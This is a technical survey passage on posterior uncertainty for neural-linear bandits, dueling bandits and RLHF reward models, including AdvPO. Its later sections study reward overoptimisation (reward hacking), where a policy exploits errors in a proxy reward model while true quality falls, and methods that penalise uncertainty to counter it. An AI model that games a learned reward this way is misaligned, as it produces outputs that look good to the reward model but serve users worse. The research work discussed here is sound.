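The agent does not use the network's own output layer to choose actions. By default, Riquelme and colleagues retrained the network every 20 steps but updated the linear posterior after every step. They also maintained a posterior over the noise variance rather than fixing it in advance.

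They compared this agent with many others on bandit problems made from real datasets. The results varied a lot by dataset. On sensor readings from the space shuttle, the neural-linear agent had 0.9% of the regret of random choice, against 2.9% for a greedy network and 7.3% for a Bayesian linear regression on the raw contexts. On joke recommendations the order was reversed, with 75% for the neural-linear agent, 70% for the greedy network and 62% for the linear regression.

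Methods that learned the features and their uncertainty together by gradient descent often did badly. An online agent has to act before such training converges, and half-trained uncertainty estimates led to poor decisions, which then determined what data the agent collected next. The neural-linear agent avoids this problem because it computes the posterior exactly for whatever features it currently has.

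### The wheel task

Few of those datasets needed much exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed a task that did. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that when the point is further than $\delta$ from the centre, one of them, determined by the point's quadrant, gives about 50. Trying one of these four when the point is within $\delta$ of the centre loses only about 0.2 in reward, while choosing the first action when the point is further out loses about 48.8.

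As $\delta$ approaches 1, the ring gets thinner and the large reward becomes harder to find. Every agent began by trying each action three times. With $\delta = 0.99$, those trials had only a 6% chance of yielding the large reward even once. The table gives total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing actions at random, averaged over 50 runs.

| $\delta$ | Points in the outer ring | Greedy network | Bootstrapped networks | Neural-linear | Linear regression on raw contexts |
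|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 44.9 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 89.9 | 90.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 104.7 | 102.6 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 104.2 | 101.8 | 52.6 | 42.6 |

The greedy network did no better than chance once the ring was thin. The bootstrapped agent, which trains several networks and follows one at random, also got stuck, possibly because all its networks predicted that the first action was best. The neural-linear agent did far better than either, but a Bayesian linear regression on the two raw coordinates did about as well with no network. The wheel therefore shows the value of sampling from a good posterior but gives little evidence about learned features.

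### Feature drift

Step 2 of the loop takes a lot of computation because it passes all past data through the network after every retraining. If the agent skipped it, the posterior would no longer match the features, because retraining changes what the features measure and the posterior's mean and precision matrix would still refer to the old ones.

In the worked example from the previous section, the weight on detail was less uncertain than the weight on formality. Suppose retraining swaps the two features and their output weights. The predictions stay the same, but the stored covariance matrix now assigns the smaller uncertainty to formality, even though no annotator has ever compared responses on formality. If retraining instead doubles every feature and halves every weight, the predictions again stay the same, but the stored covariance matrix makes the error bars twice as long.

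Recomputing everything solves this, but if the network retrains at a fixed interval, the total work grows with the square of the number of steps, and the agent must keep all its data. Riquelme and colleagues tried keeping only recent data but abandoned the approach because the agent lost what it had learned from older examples.

Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed a repair called likelihood matching. The agent keeps a small buffer of recent examples and translates the old posterior into the new features, so that the predicted reward of each buffered example keeps its old mean and variance. For the mean, the agent simply takes the output weights of the retrained network. For the variance, let $\tilde z_j$ be the old features of example $j$, $z_j$ its new features and $\tilde H$ the old precision matrix. The agent looks for a covariance matrix $A$ that solves

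$$\min_{A \succeq 0}\; \sum_j \big(z_j^\top A\, z_j - s_j^2\big)^2, \qquad s_j^2 = \tilde z_j^\top \tilde H^{-1} \tilde z_j .$$

Each predicted variance is linear in the entries of $A$, so this is a least-squares problem with the constraint that $A$ has no negative eigenvalues. The agent then uses the result as the prior for a new linear regression on the buffer.

The method assumes that the expected reward is linear in the features after every retraining, with different weights each time. Zahavy and Mannor call this assumption strong and possibly unrealistic. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) relaxes it to approximate linearity and replaces the full optimisation with one gradient step per round, on the same batch that trains the network.

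Nabati and colleagues first checked whether features drift during training. In theory, they barely move if the network is wide enough. In networks of 50 to 1,024 units, the features moved less as width increased, but they changed for a significant part of training at every width. Nabati and colleagues then tested several agents on 11 datasets. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that random choice scored 0 and the best agent scored 1. With 100 buffered examples per action, likelihood matching averaged 0.917, about the same as an agent that kept all its data (0.914). Without a prior from the old posterior, the average was 0.588.

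A third agent kept adding to its old precision matrix without translating it, and averaged 0.832. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from keeping a rough record of how much data the agent had processed, and only a quarter from expressing that record in the right features. The average hides some large differences. On a dataset of truck failures, the untranslated matrix scored 0.259 and likelihood matching scored 0.745.

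The repair would probably not work as well for a reward model. With 50 features, as in these experiments, a covariance matrix has 1,275 free entries, and 100 buffered examples already leave most of them undetermined. A reward model with 2,048 features would have about 2.1 million. In directions that the buffer does not cover, the new matrix depends on where the optimisation started. The pseudocode of Nabati and colleagues also counts recent examples more than once, because the agent adds the buffer to an old posterior that already includes it, which makes the error bars too short.

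The repair is also less necessary in reward modelling. Comparisons are short texts that take little space to store, so the main burden is the computation needed to run them through the body again. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the body. If they keep training it, they can refresh the posterior whenever they retrain.

### Bandits on pretrained language models

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, built bandit agents on GPT-2. They replaced its word-predicting layer with a linear one that predicts the reward of each action. The agents moderate comments, either publishing each one or holding it back. Publishing a harmless comment earns 1, publishing a toxic one earns −0.5, and holding a comment back always earns 0.5.

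With these rewards, an agent should publish a comment only if the chance that it is toxic is below one third. In the first of the four datasets, 36% of comments were toxic, so an agent that cannot yet distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones earns slightly more by publishing nothing. But holding back a comment always earns 0.5, so the agent learns nothing about toxicity from the reward. A greedy agent that starts out too cautious may never improve.

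The agents processed 100 batches of 32 comments. Four of them used Thompson sampling, each with a different approximation to the posterior:

- **Dropout** switches off random units of the network at every decision.
- **Diagonal Laplace** covers all the weights but ignores the correlations between them.
- **Last-layer Laplace** uses the full curvature matrix of the final layer.
- **An epinet** is a small extra network that turns random inputs into variation in the predictions.

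Over 20 runs, last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four datasets, and the epinet also beat the greedy agent on all four. Dropout merely matched the greedy agent on two datasets, and diagonal Laplace merely matched it on one. The greedy agent's results varied widely between runs, and in some runs it settled permanently on the worse action. Last-layer Laplace also did best when Felicioni and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. With the smaller model, a run took up to 45 minutes with either Laplace method and about 30 minutes with the greedy agent.

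Felicioni and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights after every batch. Their recursive formula for the precision matrix adds each new batch's information to the old matrix without translating the old matrix into the new features. In principle, likelihood matching corrects this mistake. The agent still came first, which is consistent with Nabati and colleagues' finding that an untranslated matrix retains most of the benefit. Fine-tuning a pretrained model may also move the features less than training from scratch, because the training loss penalised large changes to the weights.

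### Choosing two responses

Language-model feedback fits the dueling bandit, a variant in which the learner picks two responses to each prompt and observes which one wins. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes two measures of regret. Average regret is the mean shortfall of the two responses from the best available one, and weak regret is the shortfall of the better of the two. If the learner pairs the best response with one that is a point worse, the average regret is 0.5 and the weak regret is zero. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), regret depends only on the first response, since users can pick whichever response they prefer. The number of queries to annotators is a separate measure.

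Regret matters most when real users read the responses. Paid annotators lose little by reading a bad response, so developers who buy labels care mainly about the quality of the final model. Thompson sampling isn't ideal for improving the final model because, as Riquelme and colleagues point out, it never takes an action that has no chance of being the best, even when the result would be informative.

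A single draw from the posterior has only one best response, so dueling Thompson sampling needs another rule for choosing the second response. Cercola and colleagues, who use a last-layer Laplace posterior, combine two rules. The language model generates several candidate responses, and the one with the highest sampled reward becomes the first response.

The learner should draw one weight vector and score every candidate with it, because all candidates share one head and their errors are correlated. In the earlier example of two very formal responses, a learner using one shared draw picks the response with the higher mean 89% of the time. With separate draws for the two rewards, it would pick that response only 55% of the time, because the uncertainty about formality would no longer cancel.

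The first rule for choosing the rival, called Sparring, picks a candidate at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher predicted win scores. The second, MaxVar, picks the candidate whose probability of losing to the first response has the largest posterior variance. The two rules differ under the posterior from the worked example when the first response has features $(2,0)$ and the two possible rivals have features $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. Both rivals have a mean reward of 0.88, so Sparring doesn't favour either. The variance of the win probability is about 0.02 for the first rival and 0.10 for the second, so MaxVar picks the second.

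When the margin's standard deviation $s$ is small, this variance is roughly $(p(1-p))^2 s^2$. MaxVar therefore tends to skip pairs with a nearly certain winner, even if the exact margin is uncertain.

A mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines the two rules:

$$J(y') = \alpha\,\frac{S_{\text{spar}}(y') - \text{mean}}{\text{s.d.}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{S_{\text{var}}(y') - \text{mean}}{\text{s.d.}} .$$

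The choice of rival depends only on Sparring at $\alpha = 1$ and only on MaxVar at $\alpha = 0$. If all the posterior variances are too large by the same factor, standardising the scores roughly cancels it, so a poorly chosen overall scale does little harm to the choice of rival. The drawback is that MaxVar's part of the exploration never fades, because standardising gives it as much influence as it had at the start even when every variance has become tiny.

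### Tests on a curved valley and a small language model

Cercola and colleagues first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose minimum lies in a long, curved valley. The learner never receives the function's value, only which of two points is better. They compared the method with preferential Bayesian optimisation, which models the hidden function with a Gaussian process, and limited each run to ten hours.

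In two dimensions, the neural method's final error was on average 44% lower over five runs than that of the Gaussian process, which completed only about 850 queries in the time available. In five dimensions, the neural method reached the Gaussian process's final error 200 queries sooner. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the neural method completed all 4,000. In 50 dimensions, the Gaussian process was infeasible, and the neural method was still improving when its time ran out. In a separate two-dimensional test with 38 runs, $\alpha = 0.5$ needed the fewest queries.

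Cercola and colleagues attribute the difference to the cubic growth of the Gaussian process's computation. That explains the trend, but probably not the early failures. After 650 comparisons, a Gaussian process has at most 1,300 points to model. Their covariance matrix takes about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes of memory. A more efficient implementation could probably have handled many more comparisons.

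The language-model test used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, both to write the responses and as the body of the reward model. Another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the annotators. The baseline drew its two responses at random. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Method | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
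|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| MaxVar only ($\alpha = 0$) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Sparring only ($\alpha = 1$) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Active selection beat random pairs at every value of $\alpha$ in both experiments. With 1,400 comparisons, the best gain was 3.6 percentage points, which Cercola and colleagues report as a 6% relative improvement, and the value of $\alpha$ made almost no difference. With 3,500 comparisons, Sparring alone gained 8.6 points. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is more certain, which is plausible, but the evidence is a single run. The baseline also scored lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, and noise of that size could easily change the order of the other methods.

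The test also does not isolate the value of the posterior. The active method chose among several candidates, while the baseline took random ones. Sparring relies largely on predicted scores, which a point estimate also supplies. Comparing against the same selection rule without a posterior would show how much the uncertainty contributed.

The method as described freezes the body, but in this experiment the last two layers were trainable, about 6 million weights or 16% of the model. The reward model was updated every 200 comparisons, so its features drifted. The posterior over the 512 head weights did not include uncertainty in the other trainable weights.

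Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and an accuracy of about 60% is not far above guessing. The computation would easily carry over to a larger model, but the gain in accuracy might not. A larger body has better features, which could make random comparisons more effective and leave less room for improvement. It also has more features, and with 4,096 features and 1,400 comparisons, most directions would have no data, so the prior would determine their error bars. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and left policy training and human annotators to future work.

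### What theory guarantees

The guarantees are strongest when the features are fixed. For linear Thompson sampling with numerical rewards and $D$ features, Zahavy and Mannor cite a bound of order $D^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ on total regret after $T$ steps. The average regret per step then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if the Gaussian model of the rewards is wrong.

Das and colleagues prove a related result for comparisons. They assume that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is exactly $w^* \cdot z$ for some bounded $w^*$, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that best explain the comparisons within the same bound. With high probability, the true weights lie in a confidence ellipsoid around $\hat w$:

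$$(w^* - \hat w)^\top H\,(w^* - \hat w) \le \beta^2 .$$

The matrix $H$ is the weighted precision matrix from the previous section, so the ellipsoid has the same shape as the contours of the Laplace posterior. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any margin is then at most $\beta s$, or $\beta$ posterior standard deviations. This bound is guaranteed but wide, because $\beta$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{D \log t}$ with the number of comparisons $t$. For a head with 512 weights, $\sqrt{D}$ alone is about 23, so the guaranteed interval extends more than 20 posterior standard deviations on each side.

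Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, searches all prompts and pairs of responses and requests a comparison of the pair with the largest $s$. In outline, its guarantee follows from a limit on how much the determinant of $H$ can grow. A comparison with weight $c = p(1-p)$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + c s^2$. Over $T$ comparisons the determinant can grow only by a factor of about $T^D$, so $c s^2$ averages at most about $D \log T / T$. The algorithm always picks the most uncertain pair, so every other pair is at least as certain. Multiplying the remaining uncertainty by $\beta$ bounds the reward the final policy can lose on any prompt. This bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It also grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is again the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$.

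Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has $N$ prompts, each with two responses. For all but one prompt, the feature difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$. For the exceptional prompt it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights point in the direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which gives both kinds of pair the same positive margin. A learner that has seen only ordinary prompts puts all its weight on the first feature and therefore picks the worse response to the exceptional one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, this happens with probability at least 98%. The active algorithm would select the exceptional prompt by its second query, because a comparison on an ordinary prompt leaves the second feature uncertain.

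The failure looks serious partly because Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt. In this example, the learner loses 9.2 points of reward on one prompt in 10,000, or about 0.001 points averaged over all prompts. Random selection is dangerous when rare prompts matter, as they may for safety, but the example does not show that it harms average quality.

Verma and colleagues drop the assumption of a linear reward. Their learner fits a neural network to the comparisons, takes the response with the highest predicted reward, and picks the rival by Thompson sampling or by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The analysis relies on a property of very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training. The output is then almost linear in the change of the weights:

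$$h(x;\theta) \approx g(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $g(x;\theta_0)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at the start of training. These gradients act as fixed features, so the linear theory applies again. A last-layer posterior uses one part of them, because the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the embedding.

A neural network has so many weights that a regret bound depending on their number would be too loose. Verma and colleagues instead use an effective dimension $\tilde d$, which measures how many directions the feature differences spread over. Their regret bound grows like $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$, so it is useful only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

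The required width is a bigger obstacle. After $t$ comparisons, the error of the linear approximation is proportional to $t^{4/3} m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the width. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of $10^{24}$ is needed to keep this error below 1 for 1,000 comparisons. The experiments used networks with 50 units per layer and, unlike the theory, recomputed the gradients at the current weights in every round. The method beat linear baselines on two artificial non-linear reward functions, but the theorem does not explain this result.

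The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) draws a complete value function, which predicts future reward at each step, from a posterior over a class of functions. It requires neither linearity nor a very wide network. Regret again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by factors that measure the size of the class. One factor, the Bellman eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each can still surprise a learner who has seen the earlier ones. The class must contain the true value function and be closed under the Bellman equation, which computes the value at one step from the value at the next.

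In the main analysis, Feng and Fu also assume that the learner knows how each action changes the state. This assumption holds for text, where an action adds a token. A more serious problem is $\kappa$, which they set to 2 for the Bradley–Terry model. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds $1/4$, so $\kappa$ is at least 4. The regret bound is polynomial in $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards and reaches about 22,000 when margins can be as large as 10. The algorithm is also impractical for a language model, since it would have to sample from a posterior over all the weights.

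Systems that retrain the network body fall outside the theory that best matches their computations. The result of Das and colleagues assumes one fixed set of features and one true weight vector, but each retraining changes the features and, with them, the best weights. If the system keeps the old precision matrix, the matrix combines information about different sets of weights.

Recomputing all the features puts them back in the same coordinates but breaks an assumption of the proof, that the noise in each label is independent of the features of its pair. After retraining, the features depend on that noise because the network learned from the labels. The wide-network theory avoids this problem by using gradients from before training began.

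A frozen body also avoids this problem, as long as it was not trained on the same comparisons. The remaining assumption is that the true reward is linear in the features. If no weight vector can reproduce the annotators' preferences, more comparisons shrink the ellipsoid around the best linear fit but do not remove that fit's error.

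## AdvPO: optimising a policy against the head's confidence region

A learner that can still ask for labels has reason to try uncertain responses, but training a policy on a fixed set of comparisons calls for caution about them, because the policy will drift towards responses whose scores are too high. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues built this caution into policy training with AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), which looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable head weights within a region around the fitted ones.

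### The uncertainty estimate

AdvPO starts from an ordinary trained reward model. It passes both responses of every comparison through the body and sums the outer products of their embeddings:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(z_i^+ z_i^{+\top} + z_i^- z_i^{-\top}\big).$$

The uncertainty of a response with embedding $z$ is then

$$U(z) = b\,\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}.$$

The theorem supporting the formula assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix, which records how similar the training examples are under such a network's kernel, is positive definite. Under these assumptions, the error in the reward is at most $U(z)$ plus a constant with probability $1-\delta$. The constant covers error in the body. Zhang and colleagues drop it because it is the same for every response, so $U$ measures only error in the head's weights.

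In theory, $b$ follows from the data and $\delta$, but Zhang and colleagues tuned it. They tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$ and kept the value that stabilised the uncertainty late in training and gave the highest validation reward. The multiplier $b$ was therefore at most 3.9, whereas the guarantee of Das and colleagues requires more than 20 for a head with only 512 weights. The tuned confidence region has no known probability of containing the true weights.

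### What M counts as information

$M$ uses the embeddings of single responses instead of the differences $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$. Writing $m_i$ for the average of the two embeddings in a pair shows the effect of this choice:

$$M = \lambda I + \tfrac12\sum_i d_i d_i^\top + 2\sum_i m_i m_i^\top .$$

The first sum is half the unweighted matrix $V$ from earlier. The second sum has no counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model. Including it means treating the data as informative about whatever the two responses share, even though that cancels from every comparison. $M$ is exactly the precision matrix of the ratings model with a noise variance of 1, which assumes that annotators gave every response a numerical score.

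Take the earlier worked example, with $\lambda = 1$ and differences of $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and suppose that all six responses had a formality of 5. Let the pairs be $(2,5)$ against $(1,5)$, twice, and $(3,5)$ against $(1,5)$. Then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 21 & 50\\ 50 & 151\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight on formality keeps its prior standard deviation of 1 under $V$, but its standard deviation falls to 0.18 under $M$, even though no annotator has chosen between a formal response and an informal one. If two new responses are equally detailed and differ by 5 in formality, the standard deviation of their margin is 5 under $V$ and 0.88 under $M$.

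A similar gap could easily arise in real data. Suppose each French prompt in a dataset came with two French responses and each English prompt with two English ones. $M$ then contains plenty of information about the language of a response. If the policy starts to answer English prompts in French, $M$ makes the reward look well supported, even though none of the comparisons show whether people want this.

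A related problem is that the theorem doesn't state a convention for the reward's zero, which its bound requires. Adding 100 to every true reward would leave the labels unchanged but add about 100 to the error that the theorem bounds. The proof also borrows its confidence region from bandits in which each observation depends on a single feature vector, whereas a comparison depends on two.

Still, $M$ has a practical advantage for scoring single responses. Error bars built on differences can be long because of the prompt alone, as described earlier, whereas those from $M$ are long for responses unlike the ones in the training data. $M$ is therefore a reasonable way to detect novel responses, and the reward may be less accurate for these even where the theorem doesn't apply.

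### The max-min objective

AdvPO compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred or samples from the starting policy. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. Under head weights $w$, the policy's average lead over the references is $w \cdot g$. With $\hat w$ for the fitted weights and $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, the objective is

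$$\max_\pi \; \min_{(w-\hat w)^\top M (w - \hat w)\,\le\, b^2} \; w\cdot g \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The inner problem minimises a linear function over an ellipsoid, so it has an exact solution. The most damaging direction in which to move the weights is $-M^{-1}g$, and going as far as the ellipsoid allows gives

$$w_{\text{worst}} = \hat w - \frac{b\,M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}, \qquad w_{\text{worst}}\cdot g = \hat w \cdot g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

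Training then proceeds as usual, except that each response's reward is $w_{\text{worst}} \cdot z$ instead of $\hat w \cdot z$. If the policy has drifted towards formal responses, the worst-case weights reduce the reward for formality by an amount that depends on how much information $M$ contains about it. A response that goes against the drift can get a higher reward than it would under $\hat w$. $g$ and the worst-case weights change with the policy, but $M^{-1}$ stays fixed.

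Zhu and colleagues had already proposed the same kind of objective in 2023. Theirs used one ellipsoid of head weights, with a matrix built from feature differences, and the reference vector described earlier. AdvPO replaces that matrix with $M$, uses actual responses as references and applies the idea to a large language model.

The references keep the objective from becoming too pessimistic. Without them, $g$ would be the policy's average embedding, and the penalty would include everything that all responses have in common. The penalty is zero when the policy's average embedding matches that of the references. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, a positive $w_{\text{worst}} \cdot g$ also guarantees that the policy beats the references on average. The paper's own explanation requires the references to have a positive average true reward, which has no clear meaning when the reward's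 zero point is arbitrary. The guarantee doesn't need this condition, and it is more useful when the references are good.

### One worst case instead of many

Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from each response's reward based on its own uncertainty. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. Relative to the references, their embeddings are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, so both are more detailed, but one is more formal and the other less. Let $\hat w = (2,0)$, $b = 1$ and $M = I$. Both responses have an estimated lead of 2.

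Penalising each response separately subtracts $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.24$ from each, which puts both at $-0.24$ and makes the policy appear worse than the references. But no single weight vector can justify both penalties, because the first requires weights under which people dislike formality and the second requires weights under which they like it.

AdvPO has to choose one weight vector for both responses. The average embedding is $g = (1,0)$, so the penalty is 1 and the worst-case weights are $(1,0)$. Under these weights, each response still scores 1 higher than its reference, so the policy appears better than the references.

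The length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, so the shared penalty never exceeds the average of the separate ones. The two penalties are equal if all the embeddings point the same way. If both embeddings had been $(1,2)$, both methods would have subtracted 2.24. AdvPO therefore penalises a systematic drift, such as every response getting longer, as much as separate penalties would, and penalises less only where errors would cancel between responses.

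That makes sense when the average reward is what matters. For the two responses above, true weights of $(2,1)$ would give leads of 4 and 0, and weights of $(2,2)$ would give 6 and $-2$. The average lead is 2 in both cases, but under the second set of weights one of the two responses is worse than its reference. Developers who worry about the worst responses therefore have a reason to prefer separate penalties. They can make these penalties milder by lowering the coefficient, but the penalties would still be based on opposite assumptions about formality.

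### Does the uncertainty track the error?

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets: Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. In a first experiment, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-based "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons in place of humans, with 30% of pairs randomly mislabelled. A 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model trained on those labels ranked 69% of validation pairs correctly on HH and 76% on TL;DR. Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the proxy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke overoptimisation.

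The proxy reward rose while the gold reward eventually fell. $U$ grew as the gap between them widened. The table shows how strongly each uncertainty estimate correlates with that gap.

| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO's $U$, one 7B model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

Together, the three 3B models have roughly as many parameters as the single 7B model, but they learned the preferences less well. Adding two more 3B models did not fix the failure on TL;DR. A larger reward model with a lightweight uncertainty estimate seems to be a better use of memory than several smaller ones.

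The correlations are less impressive than they look because the responses came from all stages of training, and both the gap and the policy's distance from its starting point tend to grow as training goes on. Any quantity that grows steadily, even the step number, would correlate strongly with the gap. The result shows that a developer can use $U$ to detect that a run is going wrong. It gives much weaker evidence that $U$ can be used to identify the overrated responses at a given step, which a penalty on individual responses needs.

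In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare $U$ with a Gaussian process on the last-layer embeddings, using 2,000 random training examples for the Gaussian process. If its kernel is linear, this method becomes Bayesian linear regression. The Gaussian process did about as well as $U$ on HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. They chose $U$ partly for this reason and left Bayesian methods to future work.

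$M$ is the precision matrix of the ratings model, so AdvPO's uncertainty estimate already comes from a Bayesian last layer. The comparison was therefore hardly a test of Bayesian against non-Bayesian uncertainty, and the difference on TL;DR must come from the smaller sample, the kernel or the settings.

### Does AdvPO improve the policy?

In the same gold-model experiment, AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the uncertainty of its responses stable. Zhang and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human preferences and compared the final policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses once in each order. When the two judgements conflicted or the result was a tie, three people voted.

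| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH, 200 prompts (win / tie / loss, %) | TL;DR, 100 prompts (win / tie / loss, %) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalties using $U$ | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Separate penalties, three 3B models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Separate penalties, three 7B models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
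| Separate penalties, five LoRA models | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The LoRA models share one base network and differ only in small sets of added weights. AdvPO beat every alternative on both datasets, including an ensemble of three models, each as large as its own.

The second row is the best test of whether uncertainty helps, because both methods in it use the references. AdvPO's lead on TL;DR is 16 points in that row, compared with 57 against plain PPO. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time on TL;DR and 7% on HH. Together the two results make a real gain likely, but its size is uncertain. In the last row, AdvPO beat its own version without references on TL;DR by as much as it beat PPO, so good references probably account for much of the TL;DR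 gain.

The experiments do not isolate the benefit of a shared worst case either, because AdvPO used references and the separate penalties it beat, which were based on the same $U$, did not. Comparing separate penalties with AdvPO without references would have isolated that benefit. Separate penalties with $U$ beat PPO by 6.5 points on HH and 20 on TL;DR, so even this simpler use of the head's uncertainty seems to help.

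Two choices in the set-up may also favour AdvPO. The first is how Zhang and colleagues selected checkpoints. For PPO, they kept the one with the highest validation reward, which tends to select an overoptimized policy when the only reward available is the learned one. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Stopping PPO by the same rule might have closed part of the gap. The second choice is that they fixed the KL coefficient at 0.05, when tuning it for each dataset would make PPO a stronger baseline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which includes AdvPO among its baselines, did this for ordinary reinforcement learning with its smaller models, trying six coefficients and keeping the best for each dataset.

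### Should uncertainty lower the reward at all?

AdvPO assumes that uncertainty should count against a response. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that a similar argument can lead to the opposite rule, where uncertainty counts in a response's favour. With a known reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy generates each response with probability proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. They ask which single number, the effective reward, should replace $r$ when the reward model returns a distribution.

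One answer treats policy training as inference. Imagine an event "this response is optimal" that has probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. With the starting policy as the prior, Bayes' rule gives exactly the best policy above. If $r$ is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the posterior. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that average is $\exp\!\big(\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)\big)$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

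$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Uncertainty raises the effective reward, because an exponential gains more from a high value of $r$ than it loses from an equally low one. (A Gaussian has no maximum to shift to zero, so the interpretation as a probability is informal here.)

The other answer introduces an adversary who may replace the posterior with a worse distribution but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. Against a Gaussian, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, which costs $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. What remains is

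$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting policy produces two responses equally often, and both have a mean reward of 1. The first reward is certain and the second has a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimistic rule gives the second response an effective reward of 2, and the trained policy produces it 7.4 times as often as the first. The pessimistic rule gives the second response an effective reward of 0, and the trained policy produces the first 7.4 times as often as the second.

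A third rule averages the training objective over the posterior. Because the objective is linear in the reward, this replaces $r$ with $\mu$ and makes no adjustment for uncertainty. In decision-theoretic terms, the optimistic rule is risk-seeking and the pessimistic rule is risk-averse. Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic rule Bayesian-optimal, but only given the exponential form of the optimality event. The preference for risk comes from that form, since Bayes' rule alone does not favour either rule.

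### When each rule is justified

Optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, makes sense while annotators are still labelling the policy's responses. An overrated response then gets a poor label, and retraining the reward model corrects the mistake. Zhu and colleagues also recommend optimism for online learning. Without new labels, the mistake remains, and the bonus pushes the policy towards the responses on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

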